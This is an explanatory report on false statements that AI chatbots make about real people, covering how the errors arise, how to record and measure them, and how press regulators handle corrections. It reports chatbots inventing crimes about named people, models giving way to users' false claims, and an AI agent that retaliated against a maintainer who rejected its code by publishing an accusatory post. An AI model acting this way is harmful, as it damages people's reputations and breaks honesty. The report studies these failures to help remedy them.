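# Correcting and retracting false statements by AI models about real people

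## How models come to say false things about real people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by choosing one likely word after another, using patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Much of that text is about people, and so are many of the questions users ask. Sometimes the answer contains a damaging falsehood about a real person, such as an invented crime or someone else's prison record. The person harmed usually turns to the provider, the company that builds the model or offers it to the public and controls how it answers.

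The best-known early case is Brian Hood's. In 2005 he was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and members of the public were telling him that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in the bribery, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). He later told The Courier that he was disturbed by the mixture of true and false statements. ChatGPT would return five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely right on names, dates and places, and then state that he had been jailed for 30 months. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, while he took the story to the press. In early 2024 he decided not to sue, largely because of the cost.

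Reuben Binns's case is much milder. In 2023 reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, found an article about whether a robot had played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. It attributed a remark on the emotional limits of robot actors to Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge". Binns is a professor at Oxford and had never made the remark, though he told Futurism that he more or less agreed with it. The article was on The Enlightened Mindset, a site with thousands of pages, most of which appeared to be machine-written. Nobody has shown which model wrote the passage. In their 2024 legal analysis, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and the law professor Lilian Edwards assume for simplicity that it was ChatGPT.

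### How the falsehood forms

A model without access to documents generates answers from its weights alone, the internal numbers set by training. A statement it produces that appears in no source is a fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

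Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern leads from a name to a birthday. Either the training text contained the fact often enough for the model to retain it, or a wrong date will look just as much like good English as the right one. They derive a lower limit on errors by imagining the same model as a classifier that has to sort valid statements from false ones:

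$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share the classifier would sort wrongly. |V| and |E| count the possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is normally small after the first stage of training. A model that can only guess whether a date is right, with a sorting error near one half, will therefore get nearly every such date wrong. It follows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect invented answers for at least a fifth of them.

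That result applies to models that have only been through the first stage of training. Later training could teach them to answer "I don't know", and sometimes does. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank.

Unlike a birthday, a criminal record is something most people don't have, but the way a question is asked often leads a model to invent one. In April 2023 the American law professor Jonathan Turley learned that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing students on a trip to Alaska that never took place, citing a Washington Post article that does not exist. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) recounts that he heard this from a fellow law professor who was researching harassment cases. Such research involves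 asking for names, and a model that guesses will supply them. A similar guess may explain the false claim about Hood. Accurate reports of the bribery affair mention him close to words like "charged" and "guilty", and most people mentioned near those words are defendants.

Models retain far more about some people than about others. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, without web search, one open question about each of 4,685 people and things. They told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name, and counted an answer as recognition only if it contained a specific true fact that the question had not given away. On average, 40% of the models recognised an ordinary working researcher and 12% recognised a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other answers were refusals, generalities, invented details or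 facts about someone else.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside a model that track whether it can recall facts about a name. By altering those signals, they could make the model invent attributes for unknown names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. If the mechanism is general, the people most at risk of false statements are those whose names are familiar enough to switch off the refusal but about whom the model has too little information to be accurate.

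Conflation attaches true facts about one person or firm to the name of another, so a model can make a false statement without inventing anything. In 2023, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer and Air Force veteran, found that Microsoft's Bing summarised his career correctly at the top of its search results and then continued: "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Every clause was true of one of the two men, but as Browning observes, the word "however" made them appear to be the same person. Shared names create many opportunities for this error. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a test set of 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, a figure that excludes namesakes without a Wikipedia page.

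Fabrication can be hard to distinguish from confusing one person with another. Browning classes Hood's case as fabrication, but other people in the affair did plead guilty, and ChatGPT may have attributed their convictions to him.

Many systems now use retrieval, which means they look up documents when asked a question and write the answer from them. This helps, but Binns and Edwards note that the model may still summarise the documents wrongly or mix in material from its training. Turley, for example, had published an opinion piece about the false accusation against him. When the Washington Post put the original question to Bing, it repeated the accusation and cited his piece as proof, according to *It's not a lie, says generative AI*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz. A denial has to state the charge, so anyone who publishes one runs the risk that a model will summarise it wrongly and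 repeat the charge as fact.

Sometimes the model accurately repeats a false source. When Futurism looked, the Hagrid article ranked among the first few Bing results for "Hagrid robot". An assistant that retrieved it could reproduce the Binns quotation word for word and cite the page correctly. Such sources keep appearing, including in more reputable places than a spam site. In May 2026 Kirkus Reviews, citing the New York Times, reported that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a printed book about AI, contained quotations that AI had misattributed or made up.

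### Where the error sits

These routes leave the falsehood in different places, so a repair works only if it is made in the right one. Correcting a web page will not change a statement that comes from the model's weights, and retraining a model will not help if it is accurately summarising a false page. The falsehood can also remain in a stored answer, such as a summary that a search service keeps and reuses, or text that someone has copied from a chat and published. Binns's quotation was copied and published in this way, so changing OpenAI's models would not change The Enlightened Mindset's page.

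| How the falsehood arose | Where it sits | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The weights | The model, or a check on its output |
| Conflation | The weights, or the step that combines retrieved pages | How the system tells namesakes apart |
| Misread page | The summarising step; the page is sound | How the model reads the page, or which pages it receives |
| False source repeated | The retrieved page | The page, or its place in the search results |
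| Any of these, once copied | A stored answer | Each copy, wherever it stands |

There are several tools for dealing with errors in a model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Model editing changes some of the weights so that the model states one fact differently. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from the model. An output filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks or changes the answer before the user sees it.

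Asking a model the same question in different phrasings can help to choose a fix. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use about ten phrasings. If any of them gets the right answer, the knowledge is in the model and changing the instructions may be enough. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, which probably requires outside information or retraining. In their tests, existing repair methods worked far better on errors that rephrasing could fix than on confabulations. In Hood's case, the test would have meant asking in ten ways what he did at Note Printing Australia.

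It is only partly clear what OpenAI did for Hood. The Courier reports that the company adjusted the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly, and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. According to Browning, the false statement disappeared with the release of version 4.0. This could mean that someone corrected that particular fact, or that a better model got it right without a specific correction.

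### How this differs from a newspaper error

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published a story with invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Shambaugh pointed out on his blog that he had never written them. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from the blog, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot had made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica replaced the story with a notice. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that an AI tool generated the quotations and that Shambaugh never said them.

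That procedure depends on conditions the press can take for granted. Every reader had seen the same words. Shambaugh could also read them and compare them with what he had written. The notice went up at the address where the story had been, so anyone who came back for the story would find it.

Binns and Edwards contrast chatbots with databases, where one can list every query that returns a given record. A language model accepts any text as input, small changes of wording can lead to quite different answers, and it picks each word partly at random, so nobody can check all the ways in which a name might come up. A falsehood can persist even when the wording of the answer changes. When Kim and colleagues varied the randomness settings, Llama models produced identical text only 34% of the time, but their answers were classified the same way 85% of the time.

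Most of these answers are also private. Hood found out only because other people told him, and he had no way to learn who else had asked. There is no edition in which to print a correction, and a note added to the next answer reaches the next person who asks, who probably never saw the false one.

The contrast weakens as the output becomes more public. A summary above search results, like the one about Battle, appears to anyone who looks up the name, including people who never meant to consult an AI, although its wording may change by next week. A chatbot's posts on a social network are closer to print. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, and when it praised Hitler there in July 2025, the company apologized at length. That was hate speech rather than a false report about a private person, but a libelous post on X would also have fixed wording and a web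 address, and the provider could delete it or post a correction beneath it.

The story that Ars Technica got wrong was about another kind of case, in which an AI agent (a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself) published an article. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib, describes turning down a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved. The agent looked into his record and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, with made-up details presented as fact. It later posted an apology. It was unclear at the time whether a human had told the agent to attack him, and Shambaugh thought either was possible.

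Such an article is as permanent as one in a newspaper. But the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, so there was no editor to write to and no company able to switch it off. Its operator eventually came forward and took it down. The agent had been switching between models from several providers, and no single provider could see everything it was doing, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Much of the post was speculation about motives, which a factual correction would hardly address. The post still persuaded people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

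### Names for the remedies

A *correction* is a published statement that an earlier statement was wrong, along with the right facts. A *retraction* is the withdrawal of a statement by whoever made it, with or without replacement facts. *Removal* is the deletion of the text, possibly without explanation. Newsrooms treat these differently. Aftermath wrote about the Ars Technica affair that publications generally edit and update an inaccurate story rather than delete it.

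A *reply* is the person's own answer to the contested statement. Where the law grants a right of reply, the publisher must publish it where the statement appeared. *Rectification* comes from data protection law. Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Article 17 gives a separate right to erasure.

By these definitions, Hood got something close to rectification from the newer ChatGPT and a sort of removal from the older one. He made the public statement of his innocence himself, through the press. He said OpenAI took no responsibility.

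### What a remedy is for

A single measure seldom achieves all four things people want from a remedy: stopping the false statement from being repeated, correcting what readers already believe, restoring the person's reputation, and deterring future cases.

Binns and Edwards argue that someone in Binns's position would care more about keeping the falsehood out of future answers than about damages, which might be very small. They add that a court order against The Enlightened Mindset would not stop ChatGPT from producing the falsehood again. But correcting the model doesn't help a Hepburn voter who read the old answer and never asked again. Even readers who see a retraction may keep reasoning from the withdrawn claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

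Reputation also depends on what other people can see. The newer version of ChatGPT cited the court judgment that praised Hood's conduct, which helps his reputation as a mayor. An error message doesn't clear him, and a suspicious reader might take it as a sign that there was something to hide.

Deterrence can even conflict with the other aims. Hood would gladly have brought a test case if he could have afforded one. But the changes to ChatGPT limited the harm to his reputation, which also limited the damages he could expect from a court and made the cost of a trial even harder to justify.

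## Recording the false statement and measuring how often it recurs

Every remedy depends on evidence of what the model wrote, and that evidence can disappear. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot told people who asked about Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, that he was a 54-year-old from the Tübingen area who had confessed in court to child abuse. It also called him a con man who defrauded widows, and gave out his phone number and home address. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, trace the crimes to trials that Bernklau had covered as a court reporter. An output filter then stopped Copilot from using his name at all, so anyone who later tried to check his complaint by asking Copilot would have found nothing.

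### What to save

The basic record consists of the exact question, any earlier messages in the same chat, the full answer, and the date and time. It should also give the product and model version, the user's location, whether web search was on, and the sources the answer cited.

A model's name may not identify the exact version that made a statement. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while Codex, its coding tool, kept using the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. Free users also got a new default model that day. If a complaint names only "ChatGPT" or "GPT-5.6 Sol", the provider therefore has to guess which system to examine.

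*A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which tested chatbots on questions from patients with damaged vision, notes that earlier studies did not consistently report model versions, query dates and prompts. The researchers recorded all of these, as well as how they accessed each model. The access method matters because a chatbot app usually adds web search and hidden instructions that a programmer who connects directly to the model doesn't get.

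The record should also include a copy of any page the chatbot cited, because the page may change. In October 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots on election information, and ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. It cited myvotega.com, a small site with a lot of AI-written content, which contained the same mistake. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that the site's owner has since fixed the page. Someone who followed the link now would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had misread an accurate source.

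It is better to record a false statement and measure how often it recurs before complaining, because a complaint may change the chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled these requests after the Post contacted them. That is good for users, but it means later tests may not show how the chatbots behaved before. An afternoon of testing is enough, so nobody needs to leave a damaging falsehood unchallenged for weeks to gather evidence.

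### What a single screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot proves that a model gave an answer once, but not that the next user will see the same answer. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the same person's birthday three times and got three different dates. A screenshot of any one of those answers would have made it look as if the model gave that date consistently.

Chatbots' answers also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable throughout, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

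If a model makes a false accusation in 3% of its answers, a complaints officer who asks the question once has a 97% chance of not seeing it. Even after 20 independent tries, the chance of not having seen it is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%. "We could not reproduce it" is therefore a weak ground for rejecting a complaint unless the officer can say how many times they tried and with which questions. One shocking answer posted by a user also doesn't show how often the model makes the accusation, because the user may have asked forty times to get it.

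Both sides need to know the recurrence rate, which is the share of relevant questions that the model answers with the false statement. Most of the effort in measuring it goes into deciding which questions are relevant.

### A test procedure

The tester should first write down in one sentence the claim that counts as a recurrence, since the wording of an error varies far more than its substance. For Brian Hood, the claim might be "Hood committed a crime in the bribery affair". An answer that he pleaded guilty or served 30 months would then count. "Hood was involved in the scandal" is harder to classify, and the tester should decide whether it counts before seeing any results.

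Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight kinds, two of which suggest what a tester should ask. In errors of *role*, the model gives someone the wrong part in real events, as happened to Hood and Bernklau. Questions about those events are the most likely to bring out the error. Errors of *identity* mix up people with similar names, so the tester should vary the name.

| Kind of question | Example from Hood's case | What a false answer means |
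|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Who is Brian Hood? | The model volunteers the accusation |
| On the topic | What did Brian Hood do at Note Printing Australia? | The setting is enough to bring it out |
| Indirect | Who went to prison over the Note Printing Australia bribes? | His name comes up although the user never mentioned him |
| Leading | How long did Brian Hood spend in prison? | The model accepts what the user has assumed |

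Each kind needs many paraphrases, including clumsy ones, because many users don't word their prompts carefully. The tester should translate them into the languages people are likely to use when asking about the person. The tester should also vary the name, with and without a middle name, a town or a job title, and include common misspellings. For Jeffery Battle, the aerospace lecturer whom Bing merged with a convicted man, "Jeffrey Battle" would be an essential variant.

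Asking the same question about invented names as a control helps to locate the cause of an error. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, made by recombining common first names and surnames. The answers for invented names show what a model will guess about anybody. If "How long did [invented name] spend in prison?" also produces the answer "30 months", the question is causing the error, and a fix tied to one name won't protect other people. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of things that don't exist, found that models treat them much like rare but real things. An invented name is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a little-known person, although the test covered concepts in general.

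The tester should ask every question in a fresh chat, with memory and personalisation off, so that an accusation in one question can't affect the next answer. They should also switch off any setting that lets the provider train on the conversation. They should then run each wording several times, preferably on different days, with web search on and, where the product allows, with it off. Magnussen and Böhme argue for separating errors that the model introduces from errors that it takes from a bad source. If the false statement still appears with search off, it comes from the model's weights.

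Software can mark the answers quickly, but it takes wording too literally. Staufer and Morehouse's automatic scoring, for example, counted "doctorate" as wrong where the reference answer was "Doctor of Philosophy". People should read at least all the doubtful answers, ideally without knowing which came before the fix and which after. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a regular audit of chatbots by a company that rates news sources, counts an answer as misinformation even if it urges caution. The same rule makes sense for accusations, because "reports say he was jailed, but please verify" still passes the accusation on to the reader.

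The report of a test should count refusals separately and give the share of correct answers alongside the share of false ones. Once the filter was in place, Copilot would have scored 0% on both false and correct answers about Bernklau, and a journalist whose name brings up nothing can lose readers and work.

### Keeping apart the questions that supply the accusation

Leading questions can greatly raise the measured rate of false answers. NewsGuard tests ten false claims circulating online with three types of prompt: an "innocent" question that asks about the claim neutrally, a leading question that assumes it is true, and a "malign" request designed to produce misinformation. In a 2026 test with French prompts, Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, gave 17 false answers out of 30, or 57%. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*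 reports false answers to 1 in 10 innocent prompts, 7 in 10 leading ones and 9 in 10 malign ones. If the test had included twice as many innocent prompts, and the rate for each type had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 45%.

Critics have told NewsGuard that such prompts are a trap. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some users do want their assumptions confirmed, and that propagandists deliberately look for ways to produce false claims. The first point applies well to private people. A neighbour who has heard a rumour will ask why Hood went to prison, and an answer that accepts the premise harms him. But that fault differs from bringing up the supposed crime when a stranger asks who he is, and a provider might fix one without the other. Even NewsGuard's innocent prompts refer to the claim, so none of its categories covers "Who is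 Brian Hood?"

A test that uses leading questions also needs some true premises, because otherwise a model that contradicts everything would get a perfect score. Such a model would correctly deny that Hood was a criminal, but it would also deny that he reported the bribery, which is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors in a prompt, uses three false statements for every true one and varies how much authority the prompt gives them.

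Answers to follow-up questions should also go in a separate column, because a false statement in the fifth message of an argument with the user is little evidence of what the model outputs without such pressure. In research backed by UNESCO and University College London, 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026).

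### The arithmetic, before and after a fix

In an invented example, a chatbot sometimes accuses a television presenter of tax fraud. A tester asks 200 questions that don't mention fraud, and 6 answers contain the accusation. The recurrence rate is 6/200, or 3%.

The true rate could be somewhat different, since another 200 questions might have produced 4 false answers or 9. A 95% interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For 6 false answers in 200, the Wilson formula, which works well for small percentages, gives an interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If users ask the chatbot 50,000 such questions a month, a rate of 3% means 1,500 false answers, and the interval is about 700 to 3,200.

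The provider now announces a fix. The tester asks 300 questions and gets no false answers. It is tempting to report a rate of zero, but a model with a low rate could easily produce a clean run of 300. To find how high the rate could be, take the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

By the statisticians' "rule of three", if a false statement appears in none of *n* test answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At 50,000 questions a month, an upper limit of 1% would allow up to 500 false answers. To lower that to 50 a month, the tester would need 3,000 answers in a row without the false statement.

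The fix still looks real, because if the rate had stayed at 3%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be about 1 in 9,000. But the improvement may have come from a general model update unrelated to the complaint. Testing the invented control names before and after helps to distinguish the two. If the model has also stopped producing accusations about those names, the improvement is probably general.

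All of this assumes that the answers are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the 300 questions were 30 wordings, each asked ten times. A wording that gets a clean answer once will probably get one again, so the tenth run adds much less information than the first. The standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same wording. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5 (also an invented figure), the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 answers provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

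| | If all answers are independent | If runs of a wording correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the fix (6 false in 200) | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0.6% to 14% |
| Rate after the fix (0 false in 300) | up to 1% | up to 5.5% |
| False answers a month after the fix | up to 500 | up to 2,750 |
| Chance of a clean run if the rate were still 3% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 5 |

The last row matters most because it shows that, with correlated prompts, the same clean run that looked like near-certain proof of a repair could be luck. Every answer in a clean run is the same, so the tester has to estimate the strength of the correlation from the earlier test, by checking whether the six false answers came from six wordings or from one.

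The easiest fix is to ask 300 wordings of the question once each instead of 30 wordings ten times each. The wordings need to differ substantially, since "Who is he?" and "Who's he?" are nearly the same question. It is also wise to withhold some wordings from the provider, which could otherwise, even unintentionally, correct only the answers to the questions on the list.

Converting a percentage to a monthly number works only if the test questions resemble what users ask. Providers can sample questions from their logs. Outsiders have to guess the mix, so it is better for them to publish a rate for each kind of question than one total.

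### What published tests have measured

Nobody has yet built a standard test for false statements about people, and the available figures come from tests designed for other purposes. Magnussen and Böhme searched incident databases, data protection complaints and the legal and technical literature. They found very few documented cases, many of which came to light through a complaint.

The Washington Post's test comes closest to measuring false statements about real people, because it found politicians listed in the wrong contests. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and received more than 3,000. In one for Wyoming, Anthropic's Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as rival candidates for the US Senate. Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. The headline rates are for congressional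 districts: 48% of the guides named no district, and 22% of those that did, or about 11% of all the guides, named the wrong one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they typically named no district.

Biographies are much less accurate when a small model writes them from memory. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), the untuned version of Qwen-3.5-4B, an open model far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, made about 12.7 factual claims per English biography, of which 5.3 were correct. In Hindi, 3.2 of 11.7 were correct. These accuracy rates are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, but the gap between English and Hindi is a good reason to test in other languages too.

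The largest study of AI answers about news in general is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reported that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. In the same release, EBU said that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, but much of that was poor sourcing rather than false statements. On the BBC's portion, the share of answers with significant issues of any type fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one, according to EBU's full report.

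NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. By January 2026 the figure for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each audit tests only ten claims, so some of the change may come from which claims were chosen. Full Fact, by contrast, saw no chatbot repeat the core misinformation on its more sensitive civic questions. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in how the two organisations question the chatbots.

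OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on facts about public figures. Its widely quoted error rates are for models that newer ones have replaced, so they don't measure how often current models make errors.

### Why an average says little about one person

An average rate of 3% could mean that every person faces a false statement in 3% of answers about them, or that three people in a hundred face one every time and the other 97 never do. A provider therefore can't answer a complaint by quoting a low average, because the complainant may be one of the three.

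News audits also measure a different kind of error. NewsGuard looks for claims that are already spreading online. No website had accused Bernklau of child abuse, so an audit that starts from a catalogue of known falsehoods could not have found that error.

Accuracy varies just as much between facts about the same person. Staufer and Morehouse found that the larger models they tested were right more than 90% of the time on facts such as a famous person's native language or date of birth, while precision for net worth or step-parents was often below 10%. For medical conditions, precision was often below 20%, even though the models' answers converged moderately well on one value. For 303 ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o reached 60% accuracy on 11 of 50 traits, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. The method had the model complete a fragment of a word, which gave it little opportunity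 to say that it didn't know, so the error rates would not carry over to ordinary chat. But the pattern suggests that a model that gets a stranger's home country right may still be wrong about his criminal record.

False statements about little-known people are the hardest to predict. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on 200 people and found that models memorise less about those with a small presence on the web, so a benchmark of celebrities will tend to understate the risk to a village dentist. But a model that doesn't recognise the dentist's name may also decline to answer, so the only way to measure the risk is to ask the model about that dentist.

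The number of questions also differs. If people ask a chatbot about the dentist 20 times a month, a rate of 3% produces one false answer roughly every seven weeks. That would barely affect a provider's statistics, but the person who receives the false answer might be a patient or a prospective employer.

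## Receiving and deciding complaints: the rules press regulators use

After someone has recorded a statement as false, somebody else has to decide whether it is false, whether the error matters and what to do about it. Press regulators have made these decisions for decades. Their rules cover many of the questions an AI provider faces, and their results show that a complaints system can have rules that look fair and still help few people.

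Most large British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Publishers fund it and agree by contract to follow its rules. The Guardian, the Financial Times and The Independent are among those that haven't joined and handle complaints themselves. Germany's counterpart is the German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat), and Ireland has a Press Ombudsman.

### Which errors count

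Clause 1 of the Editors' Code (2026), which IPSO enforces, requires newspapers to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information. They must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, which means the correction must be as noticeable as the seriousness and placement of the error require. A newspaper can therefore breach the clause by being careless or by failing to correct a significant error, but not by making an honest mistake that it corrects quickly. Unlike the privacy clause, Clause 1 has no public interest exception.

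An error is significant if it distorts the reader's understanding of the story, as IPSO's communications officer Hira Nafees Shah explains in *A question of accuracy*. One man complained about Mail Online's report of his suspended jail sentence for breaking promises to a court to stop bothering a woman. Among other things, he denied having met her on Tinder. IPSO's Complaints Committee decided that the name of the app was insignificant, because the article was about how he had treated her. It did uphold complaints about a Daily Telegraph story on strikes by doctors and nurses. The headlines mentioned a 9.3% pay offer, but neither group was eligible for it.

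The same test works for a chatbot's answers. If a man spent 30 months in prison, giving the figure as 32 will hardly change what anyone thinks of him. But any prison term was a significant error in an answer about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had exposed the bribery.

Section 3 of the German Press Code (Deutscher Presserat, *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)*, 2025) requires a publication that learns it has printed something false, especially about a person, to correct it without delay and without waiting for a complaint. The code doesn't set a threshold of significance. The correction must refer to the earlier report, make clear to readers that it was wrong, and give the true facts. Online, the publisher must attach the correction to the original article and mark any change made in the article itself.

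Another German rule requires a publisher that corrects a statement about someone to store the correction with the data it holds on that person, for as long as it keeps the data. A reporter who looks the person up years later will then find both. This is the nearest press rules come to repairing the source of an error as well as the published text. The German code also makes publications responsible for any AI-written material they publish. In March 2026 the council reprimanded Business Insider's German site for publishing a personal account, with an AI as its named author, of working from home with a small child, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026).

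### Who may complain, and what they must show

Anyone may complain to IPSO that a story is inaccurate, but only people directly affected, or groups that represent them, may complain about matters such as harassment. If a stranger complains about a story that concerns a particular person, IPSO's staff consider whether they can establish the facts without that person, and whether it would be right to publish a ruling without that person's consent. IPSO's Natalie Johnson, in *Understanding third-party complaints*, gives bereavement as an example of a subject where publishing without consent might not be right.

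A provider should also accept reports from people other than the person accused, because Hood and the law professor Jonathan Turley both learned of ChatGPT's accusations from others.

Complainants send IPSO the article, an explanation of how it breaks the Code and any supporting documents. They have four months from publication, or up to a year if the article is still online and IPSO thinks it can still investigate fairly. This time limit doesn't suit a chatbot, which may produce the same falsehood again at any time, so a provider could reasonably ask for a recent example instead.

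Under IPSO's *Our complaints process*, staff first reject complaints that raise no possible breach. The newspaper then has up to 28 days to settle the matter directly with the complainant. If that fails, a complaints officer questions both sides, who normally have seven days to answer, and tries to mediate. If mediation fails, the Complaints Committee decides the complaint and may use only material that both sides have seen. Under IPSO's *Regulations* (2024), five of the Committee's twelve members form an industry group, and the other seven include the chair. No serving editor of a newspaper that IPSO regulates may sit on the Committee. Either side can ask for an independent review, but only on the ground that the procedure was flawed.

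The Code doesn't formally assign the burden of proof on accuracy. A newspaper accused of carelessness can produce notes, interviews and documents, but when a model has invented a criminal conviction, no such records exist, and the provider can defend the statement only by finding a source afterwards. Press practice also allows for cases where nobody can establish the truth. Dagoula, Katsirea and Harrison (2025), in *The Independent Press Standards Organisation and accuracy*, note that an acceptable correction may report the person's denial or explain that the correct facts are unavailable.

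IPSO closes some complaints without telling the complainant why. If it has not replied within 21 days, it has closed the complaint, though it always replies to complaints from people the article is about.

### Where the correction goes

To decide what counts as due prominence for a correction, IPSO weighs the seriousness of the error, where it appeared, how much of the article it took up, its consequences and anything the publisher has already done about it. The correction need not be as prominent as the original, but it usually goes on the same page or further forward, unless the newspaper has an established corrections column.

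IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) describes cases in which IPSO decided how prominent a correction, ruling or apology had to be. The Press and Journal, a Scottish daily, wanted to correct a page 3 story on page 5 or 6, where it usually put corrections. IPSO refused because a place that moved between two pages was not an established column, and it required the correction to appear on page 3 or earlier. The paper then set up a fixed corrections column. When Metro's front page wrongly reported a rise in deaths from illness at home during the pandemic, IPSO made it print a reference to the ruling on the front page and the full text on page 2. After Woman's Own made false claims about the television presenter Denise Welch on its cover, IPSO set the size of the type announcing the apology.

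Ireland's rules leave less to judgment. A newspaper that loses a complaint must print the whole decision, unedited and without comment, on the same day of the week as the original article and on the same page or further forward. If the article was on the front page, the decision may appear on any of the first four editorial pages. For online publication, the Press Ombudsman's *Publication Guidelines* (2018) require the decision to stay on the homepage or among the first eight stories for 24 hours, with a link elsewhere on the site for another week. If the article stays up, it must carry a permanent and prominent link to the decision.

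The rule requiring a permanent link is the easiest of these to adapt to a chatbot, because a provider can attach a note to a stored summary or a shared conversation.

IPSO can't order an apology, but a newspaper that refuses to give one when it is clearly appropriate can be in breach of the Code. For a breach, IPSO ordinarily makes the newspaper publish a correction or a longer ruling. It may fine or expel a publisher only after a separate standards investigation. The heaviest sanction of the German press council, the Deutscher Presserat, is a public reprimand, which the publication is expected to print. The council's *Rügenabdruck an Online-Erfordernisse angepasst* requires that readers who open the offending article learn of the reprimand, but lets the publisher drop the notice after 30 days if it has amended the article. The council also gives credit to a publication that promptly put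 things right on its own initiative.

### How many complaints succeed

The Press Recognition Panel is an official body that judges whether British press regulators meet the standards set after the Leveson Inquiry into press misconduct. It compiled these figures in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026):

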